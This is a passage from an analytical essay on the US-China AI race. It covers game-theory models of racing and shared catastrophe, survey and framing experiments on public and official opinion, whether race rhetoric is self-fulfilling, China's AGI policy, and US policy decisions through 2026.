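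In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show when each game applies. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gains A and the other gains B. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

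A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with outcomes ranked as in a stag hunt.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so a shared loss of 8 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while one of 20 produces a stag hunt.

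| Outcome for one country | Shared cost of 8 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 62 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 50 | 38 |

Less hostility can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if the technology is no safer. If a country valued its rival's success at 70 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 8.

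Countries in a stag hunt may still fail to cooperate. With a shared cost of 20, a country should hold back only if it sees more than a 60 per cent chance that its rival will too. That threshold is much higher than the one in nine or one in three from the payoffs discussed earlier. If the shared cost were 60, a 20 per cent chance would be enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore think that shared fear of AGI would lead to cooperation only if each country could check what the other was doing.

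Another version of the model has many rounds, and AGI may or may not arrive in each. Countries can then threaten to accelerate permanently if a rival cheats. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime than an all-out race would. If AGI might arrive next month, a country that cheated could win before anyone had time to respond.

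### Whether a worse disaster would stop the race

In RAND's model, a large enough shared cost makes cooperation possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster does not affect when the players deploy AGI. A country that waits will still suffer the disaster if its rival's system fails, so the cost is the same whether it deploys or not, and only the prize for being first affects its decision. Tan calls the conditions in which players rush to deploy AGI despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. A smaller disaster would not stop the race either, because the prize would remain.

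The same cancellation appears in the table above. If its rival accelerates, a country does 12 points better by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 8 or 20. Tan, however, presents the cancellation as a contrast with RAND's paper, which deals with the choice before a race begins.

The argument assumes that one country's restraint has no effect on the chance of disaster. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent if a country rushes and 15 per cent if it waits, because its rival then feels less pressure. Waiting reduces the expected harm by 5 units if the disaster would do 100 units of harm, and by 50 if it would do 1,000, so the size of the disaster matters again.

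Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study rivals who respond to each other. In their model, two companies can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

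They also find that restraint is harder to maintain if companies can hide their progress for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that ignorance is safest, but in its model teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use information to learn who is ahead but not to catch a cheat. A government that wants a slowdown should probably care more about catching cheats than about hiding who is ahead.

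RAND also published a less hopeful series of games in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In these games, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. New weapons and the option of striking first make the contest less stable. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

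Tan proposes weakening the incentive to race by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the prize. One way to share it is a windfall clause, a promise to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. Sharing the prize has much the same effect as reducing enmity, because it leaves the loser less badly off.

Companies can race without being hostile to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Removing the commercial prize as the first step closes more than 90 per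 cent of the gap in risk, or 69 per cent if the model starts with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race that fast. The results therefore show what a strong commercial contest could do, but they don't measure the actual contest. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applied to all of them, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

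### What the models assume

Most of these models treat a country or company as a single rational player that knows the odds. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits. But an official who fears Chinese rule may also think China is more likely to cheat and American laboratories are more careful, so hostility could change the estimated probabilities as well as e.

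*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in a game where a company can advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely each round. The language models followed more extreme policies, while people varied more in how they played. An unsafe winner in this game risks a setback only for itself, whereas an unsafe winner of a race to superintelligence risks a disaster for everyone.

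Emery-Xu and colleagues define e as enmity "or the opportunity cost of losing the race". Nobody has measured it for a real government, and doing so would be hard because it combines feelings about a rival with beliefs about what that rival would do after winning. A treaty that limited what the winner could do, or guaranteed the loser a share of the benefits, could lower e without making the rivals like each other more.

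Speeches and news reports might also change e by persuading people that a rival's victory would be more or less terrible. Lowering e would not always be wise. If a Chinese superintelligence really would end American independence, reassuring Americans could lead them to accept a bad agreement. But if officials exaggerate that danger, the country could accept a much higher risk of catastrophe than it should. The models show what would follow from a change in e, but we would need evidence about real people to know whether speech can change it.

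## Whether wording changes what people support

Researchers have tested whether short texts about AI change the policies people support, but they have not directly tested whether political speech changes how much risk people would accept to stop a rival. The experiment closest to the dispute between the rivalry and shared-risk frames dates from June 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

### An experiment with three articles

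Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the rest read one of three continuations:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo likening China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
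- The arms-race article warned that both countries might deploy military systems they could not control. It ended with Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity article repeated that warning word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or could be made to serve the good of the world.

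The respondents then gave their views on two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other called for working hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Article | Agreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 45.9% |
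| Arms-race risk | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Only the arms-race article had a clear effect, and only on investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI chapter that discusses the experiment, reports that agreement fell by 27 per cent. That cannot mean 27 percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only about 3. Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from −2 to +2, and the average among people with an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, which is about 31 per cent of the starting score. The 27 per cent is probably a proportional fall of the same kind, which makes a drop of about 0.19 on a scale four points long sound large.

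Even this effect may be partly luck. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if no article had any effect, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of at least one result this strong. The experiment could also have missed real effects, because with about 500 people in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more.

It was also a weak test of the two frames. Every respondent, even those given no article, read about an arms race with China, so nobody answered without the rivalry frame in mind. The common-humanity article differed from the arms-race article only in its closing quotation, and people may have been reacting to Musk and Hawking as much as to the idea of a shared danger.

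The two statements were meant to conflict, but people's support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to their support for investing in military AI. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other. Among readers of the arms-race article it was −0.12, which is still weak but suggests that the article made a few more people see a conflict between the two policies.

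The Center for the Governance of AI also reports that 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment too. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation, because if the answers were nearly unrelated, the share should be close to the roughly 48 per cent of all respondents who favoured investment. The correlation is the better guide because it covers the full range of answers. Many Americans apparently wanted both to compete and to cooperate, as the governments of both countries now say they do.

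### Polls with and without a price

Polls about American leadership in AI can look contradictory even when they mostly agree. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent thought it mattered little or not at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leadership at 6 or more out of 10.

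Much of the gap comes from which answers each organisation counted. Pew's figure would have been 77 per cent if it had included people who answered "somewhat important", and RAND's would have been about 45 per cent if it had counted only scores of 9 and 10. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

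RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI, and again 72 per cent answered 6 or more. This question is about as close as polls come to measuring enmity. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China. If so, explaining AI to people may do little to change it.

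Respondents to those two surveys were not asked what they would give up for the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the lead might pass to China, and more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 poll, a majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development. So voters want the lead, but most prefer regulation when asked to choose between the two.

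Gallup found much the same in a spring 2025 survey conducted with a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. About 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and about as many thought it at least somewhat important for the country to have the most advanced AI. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar ranking from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign. That group represents musicians, actors and writers who want protection from AI companies, so its poll deserves less weight.

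In these questions, choosing safety means giving up fairly little. Respondents might take "stricter rules" to mean rules about chatbots for children or the privacy of medical records, and losing "the lead" to mean that the best model comes from Hangzhou instead of San Francisco. Someone could accept that exchange and still refuse a pause in AI development that might let China dominate the United States. The polls are good evidence against the claim that American voters reject regulation for fear of China, but much weaker evidence about their views on a slowdown on the way to superintelligence.

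In Pew's survey, 36 per cent of respondents thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, only 12 per cent thought the United States was more advanced, and a third were unsure. Yet even Amodei, who has strong reasons to stress the Chinese threat, thinks the United States is ahead. A politician who talks about protecting America's lead is therefore addressing many people who don't think America has one.

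### Preferences outside the United States

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose one proposal from each pair, so the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered without asking about it directly. They also avoided asking about China or an AI race.

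Proposals that put safety first won about 56 per cent of the time, and those that put innovation first won about 44 per cent. This 12-point gap was roughly four times the size of the preference for international over national rules. People in five countries preferred international rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes public opinion will push the two governments towards a treaty, because the publics that most want international rules are not the ones whose governments would have to accept the main limits. A more encouraging result is that, across the whole sample, respondents preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than in policing or the workplace.

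In China, the preference for safety was weaker and could have been due to chance. Innovation is also different from beating a rival, so a Chinese respondent who chose it may have been thinking about wages rather than the United States.

### Threats, longer articles and extinction

Describing a threat seems to change opinion more than calling for investment does. In September 2023, political scientists surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and gave some of them a short summary of real intelligence assessments about China. The summary covered China's military ambitions, theft of technology and subsidies, and included a warning that the risk of conflict was higher than at any time since the Cold War. The researchers attributed the summary to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts.

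Readers became more supportive of military spending, aid to strategic industries, reduced trade and limits on scientific exchange with China. The estimated effects were positive for both parties whoever the messenger was, although some were too small to distinguish from zero. A 2019 experiment by Rachel Myrick had suggested that a warning from Trump would push the parties further apart. By 2023 both parties already regarded China as a threat, which may be why the messenger mattered less.

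The summary did not significantly increase how threatening people thought China was. It may have reminded them of a danger they already believed in and given it more weight in their views on policy. The researchers also asked readers to write down their reactions, which few people do after a news report. If the result carries over to AI, warnings about Chinese models could reduce support for exchanging safety research, even among people whose view of China has not changed.

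The length and detail of a text matter too. In a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, 55 per cent of people who read a single sentence about AI's dangers supported developing it, compared with 58 per cent of people who read no such sentence. Researchers who used mock news articles of about 400 words in May 2024 found much larger changes. On a seven-point scale, an article about AI's harms worsened people's expectations of its effects by 0.80 points, and one about its benefits improved them by 0.40. The negative article raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, so it changed beliefs more than policy preferences.

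Those figures need some caution because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the comparison group but only 829 and 877 in the two groups that read an article. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI to begin with.

An article can affect support for regulation even if its subject isn't frightening. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that, among 2,142 Americans, good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

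*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives campaigners against AI catastrophe the most reason to worry, because it found that messages about human extinction were the least compelling of the six themes it tested. The survey, run in October 2025, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

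This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changed someone's mind. A message that most people find less compelling than one about their jobs might still persuade some of them. No message mentioned China, so the test cannot show whether the shared-risk frame would rank above the rivalry frame.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor showing of the extinction wording partly by the theory that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe. But in the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants failed to reproduce one of that theory's standard findings. Trippenbach and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, which is that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than losing control of a superintelligence.

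A campaign about jobs might win support for retraining or a tax on automation but not for a treaty with China. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but their experiment didn't test whether it would.

### War, crime and other metaphors

In 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a report on rising crime in an invented city, changing only a word or two between versions. Students who read that crime was a beast were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to propose tougher policing than those who read that it was a virus. Hardly any of the students thought the metaphor had influenced them.

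Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in 2014, adding a version without a metaphor and asking questions both before and after reading. In four experiments they found no difference between the beast and virus metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded a year later with new experiments that found the effect again, though it was modest. A single metaphor can probably shift some opinions under some conditions, but the size of the original result is a poor guide to how much a speech about an AI race would shift them.

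War metaphors have a mixed record as well. In 2017, Stephen Flusberg and colleagues compared articles describing a "war" and a "race" against climate change. The war article gave readers a greater sense of urgency and made them more willing to change their behaviour. Neither article was about beating another country, so the result is more relevant to treating misaligned AI as a common enemy than to rivalry with China.

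But war language may also make restraint less attractive. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found in 2015 that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit behaviour that raises their risk of it, such as drinking alcohol. If the finding applies to AI, calling misaligned AI an enemy could increase support for building defences but reduce support for a slowdown, which requires giving something up rather than attacking. Nobody appears to have tested this. However, Francesca Panzeri and colleagues found during the COVID-19 pandemic that describing it as a war had no general effect on how Italians reasoned about it.

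### What is known about officials

Voters don't negotiate treaties or set export controls, and there is much less evidence about the people who do. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the largest experiment on policymakers and AI. In late 2021, the researchers and a think tank sent emails about AI to about 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only introduced the think tank. The stories and information stressed either economic and geopolitical competition, including with China, or ethical harms, such as the wrongful arrest of a man misidentified by facial recognition.

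Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the plain introduction, about as much as expert information did. This is again a proportional increase, so if 10 legislators in 100 had responded to the introduction, 13 would have responded to a story. The competition and ethics framings worked equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar. A legislator might click on an email about China and then vote for strict regulation. The person clicking may often have been an assistant, since *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* says the emails went to "state legislative offices". State legislators also have little to do with foreign policy. The experiment shows that the rivalry frame was not especially effective at getting their attention in 2021.

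Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, however, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is some evidence from an experienced observer, but it doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the facts. Congress may have acted on some of those issues because China was in fact involved. Officials may also use the word because they think voters respond to it, though the polls on regulation give some reason to doubt that voters do.

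Findings about the public may still offer a reasonable first guess about how officials respond. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects from studies of both political elites and ordinary people, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. But officials have advisers and intelligence briefings, and they hear from lobbyists on every side. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed in 2004 that when people hear two opposing frames together, they tend to rely on their own values. A frame that persuades a voter who has never thought about AI may have no effect on an official who has heard it many times.

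Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated respondents with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared somewhat less than others about putting safety first. They call this group an elite, but few of its members would have had any say in AI policy.

Wargames bring researchers closer to real decision-makers. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024 its organisers reported on 43 games, concluding that races between teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But they based this on their experience as facilitators and did not set out to compare teams with different briefings. Such an experiment is possible with experts, since Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts for a game about a crisis between the United States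 and China. It would be small, though, because players decide in teams, and 200 experts might provide only a few dozen decisions.

### What a better experiment would need

A decisive experiment would give everyone the same facts about AI and change only the frame. One group could read that the danger is China taking the lead, another that it is losing control of AI, which would harm both countries, and a third that misaligned AI is a common enemy. A comparison group would read the facts with no mention of a race, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's comparison group did read about one. Every version should quote the same expert, or none.

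To detect a difference of 3 percentage points reliably, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, nearly nine times as many as Zhang and Dafoe had. Four groups would require almost 18,000 people, and a parallel survey in China would require the same number. Chinese respondents might hesitate to criticise their government's policy, so researchers there would need methods that hide individual answers.

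Researchers should ask about trade-offs rather than whether leadership is important. For example, they could ask what chance of a catastrophe people would accept to keep China from reaching superintelligence first, and see whether the answer changes with the frame. They should ask again several weeks later, after respondents have heard other arguments, because a change that disappears in a week is unlikely to affect a treaty that takes years to negotiate.

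To test whether wording affects officials, researchers could randomly assign different briefings to teams in a wargame and record whether each team shares a safety test, delays a training run or reports an accident to the other side. Researchers would have to repeat the game many times to get enough teams, ideally with serving officials from both countries. Governments already run such exercises and could vary the briefings themselves, though they might not publish the results.

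## Whether talk of a race describes the competition or drives it

Experiments on wording measure how a message affects the people who read it. But officials in Beijing also hear American speeches about beating China, and they may react even if the speeches change few minds in the United States. If they react by speeding up China's AI development, a race that began mainly as talk could become real.

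### The claim that race talk fulfils itself

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. A sound bank fails because its depositors think it will fail and withdraw their money. Their belief is false at first, but acting on it makes it true. The equivalent for AI would be if Americans raced to AGI because they wrongly believed China was racing, and China then started racing in response.

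In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race talk and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, arguing that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one ("The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. According to the paper, the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race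 to AGI is under way, although they think some people believe one has started.

The two countries may still be competing. RAND distinguishes five national races: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world market, and to manage its large-scale risks. China could be trying hard to win the military and economic races without trying to reach AGI first.

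False beliefs about a rival have contributed to an arms build-up before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union overtook the American total by about 1970. The episode shows how a false alarm could feed a race, but the Soviet Union had its own reasons to build missiles, so it is unclear how much of this race the alarm caused.

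### Companies that promote the story

Transformer's article on Silicon Valley is based on a 2026 paper about how technology companies promote the race story. The article's author wrote the paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The earliest example involving AGI dates from 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

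Companies have also used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his prepared notes also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Google and OpenAI objected to state AI laws in their submissions, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws that affect the most advanced models.

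These examples do not prove that the companies invented the race, because a company can also profit from describing a real rival. Governments also had their own reasons to promote the story. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the narrative largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Axios reporters wrote that whatever President Biden's senior officials said in public, every background conversation with them came back to China. Because the officials kept raising China in private, their concern was probably sincere.

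They may have picked up this belief from people with a stake in the matter. Transformer traces the Biden administration's views partly to Eric Schmidt, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. RAND and CSET both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. So some of the people who spread the idea of a race to AGI were worried about catastrophe and were not mainly trying to sell AI.

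### What China is trying to build

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise productivity and help the country cope with an ageing population. The government's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed whole economies without giving the first country to use them permanent control over the rest.

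The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as Concordia AI's newsletter translates it in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). This reference to AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document that mentions AI about 30 times. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that "exploring" may show doubt that building larger models is the only way to more general AI, or reluctance to commit the country to a disputed concept.

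The Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so the sentence may be an even weaker commitment than it seems in English. But Qian (2026) points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, which makes the weaker reading harder to defend. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it.

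Public plans would not reveal a secret project, so what China does with its chips is better evidence. A large state project to build AGI would need to centralize computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project so far, though the government could still start one.

Investment figures are harder to interpret. Transformer compares the total of roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, raised through funding rounds and its stock-market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. That comparison leaves out China's largest companies, including Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. American companies still spend far more, but China's lower spending could reflect a shortage of chips and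 capital more than a lack of ambition.

Several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek and Z.ai have long named it as a goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said AGI was only a beginning and AI would go on to superintelligence. Wu thinks AI systems that act in the physical world could learn from the results and improve themselves. Many leading Chinese scientists also expect AGI to need a body. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a trial of this approach in Wuhan and plans to extend it nationwide.

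Other laboratories are automating AI research without calling it a race to AGI. Qian cites the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Researchers have practical reasons to do this work whatever they believe about AGI, so someone who searches only for Chinese speeches about superintelligence could miss the work most likely to produce it.

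Silence is also weak evidence in a country where the government controls public debate. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) describes AI in China as primarily a state-led project. In 2025 Xi Jinping urged the government to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy, and the state directs banks, companies and research institutes towards goals it considers strategic. Chinese founders have learned to leave grand statements about the purpose of AI to the Communist Party. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which gives the government a more direct interest in a company trying to build AGI.

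Military programmes are another sign of competition. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, asserts that China's policy of combining civilian and military technology is driving an AI build-up, but offers no measurements. The Chinese military's reported use of DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles is more specific evidence. It shows that the military wants useful AI now, but reveals little about whether the government wants to be first to superintelligence.

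Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a competition. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen has called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. Abiri reads such statements as describing a fight for national survival. The quoted language doesn't support that reading, but it does show that the rivalry frame is not purely Western. Overall, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government is competing hard over AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but that it has not made reaching AGI first a national goal.

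### Whether China is responding to American talk

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. DigiChina's *Forum* on the session includes a comment that Chinese leaders were increasingly worried about American technology controls and that there was a growing sense that the United States intended to race to AGI. If so, American talk of a race had reached Beijing and changed expectations there.

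Talk of a race may also have weakened Chinese supporters of caution. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, while Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it describes a way that rhetoric in Washington could affect decisions in Beijing.

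Export controls probably affected Chinese policy more than speeches did. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in technology, and a government that cannot buy the best chips would want to make its own with or without talk of a race. But race talk helped bring about the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how American concern in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI became concern that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. On this account, race talk changed Chinese policy indirectly, by changing American policy.

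The last step of the prophecy has not happened, since a plan to "explore" AGI is not a plan to win a race to it. Some of China's recent moves even point towards more caution. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time in public. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese officials treated the safety of basic models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and take it more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies warns that it is unclear whether Xi meant the kind of misalignment that safety researchers fear. But if Lu is right, catching up in a race can make a government more careful.

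### From words to American decisions

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its opponents warned that it would help China, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The warnings about China may still have influenced him, but the veto is poor evidence that they were decisive.

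The same argument later failed in Congress. Advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws, quoted in Lawfare, warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand." The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A decision in May 2026 is the clearest sign that concern for the US lead over China can affect policy. Trump was about to sign an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which the government would test powerful new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Sheehan quotes him explaining that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead." On 2 June he signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30.

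A full 90-day wait before release would have equalled a quarter to a half of the American lead, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. But companies could have kept developing their next models during the wait, so the lead in research would have shrunk by much less. Trump may also have had other reasons and found China the easiest one to give. He still signed an order two weeks later, when the competition with China had hardly changed, so his concern for the lead weakened the policy but did not prevent it.

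On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department, citing security, used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, although the June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

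Thinking about AI as a security matter can therefore lead to restraint. Officials who see a model as something like a weapon have a reason to keep it from the public as well as to build it quickly. But the withdrawal restricted access to two finished models for 19 days and did not stop Anthropic from developing stronger ones. A government that wanted only to beat China might also restrict access, to keep Chinese developers from copying a model or Chinese hackers from using it. China may make similar choices, since media reports in the summer of 2026 suggested it was considering limits on foreign access to its open models.

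RAND's list of five races offers another way to combine competition with caution. If dangerous AI incidents become common, the country that handles them best may gain an advantage in the other races, so a politician could argue for safety rules as a way to beat China. This argument works best for measures that help a country even if no other country adopts them, such as protecting power grids from AI hackers. It works less well for a limit that would slow the leading country down.

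### When both sides loosen their rules

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. If two rival countries both act on this belief, the result is "mutually assured deregulation". Suppose a testing rule delays each country's companies by three months. If both governments drop it, neither gains time on the other, and both lose the protection the tests provided.

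Abiri argues that the policy fails even on its own terms. It assumes that speed creates a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. It assumes that rules slow companies down, but clear rules can also attract investment and make liability more certain. And it assumes that a faster country is a safer one, but weaker oversight could make it easier for others to spread disinformation or develop biological weapons, and could eventually leave people with AGI they cannot control.

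The figures on the lead are the weakest part of this argument because they cover a short period. Sheehan thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage, and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even a brief lead in models with such abilities could matter.

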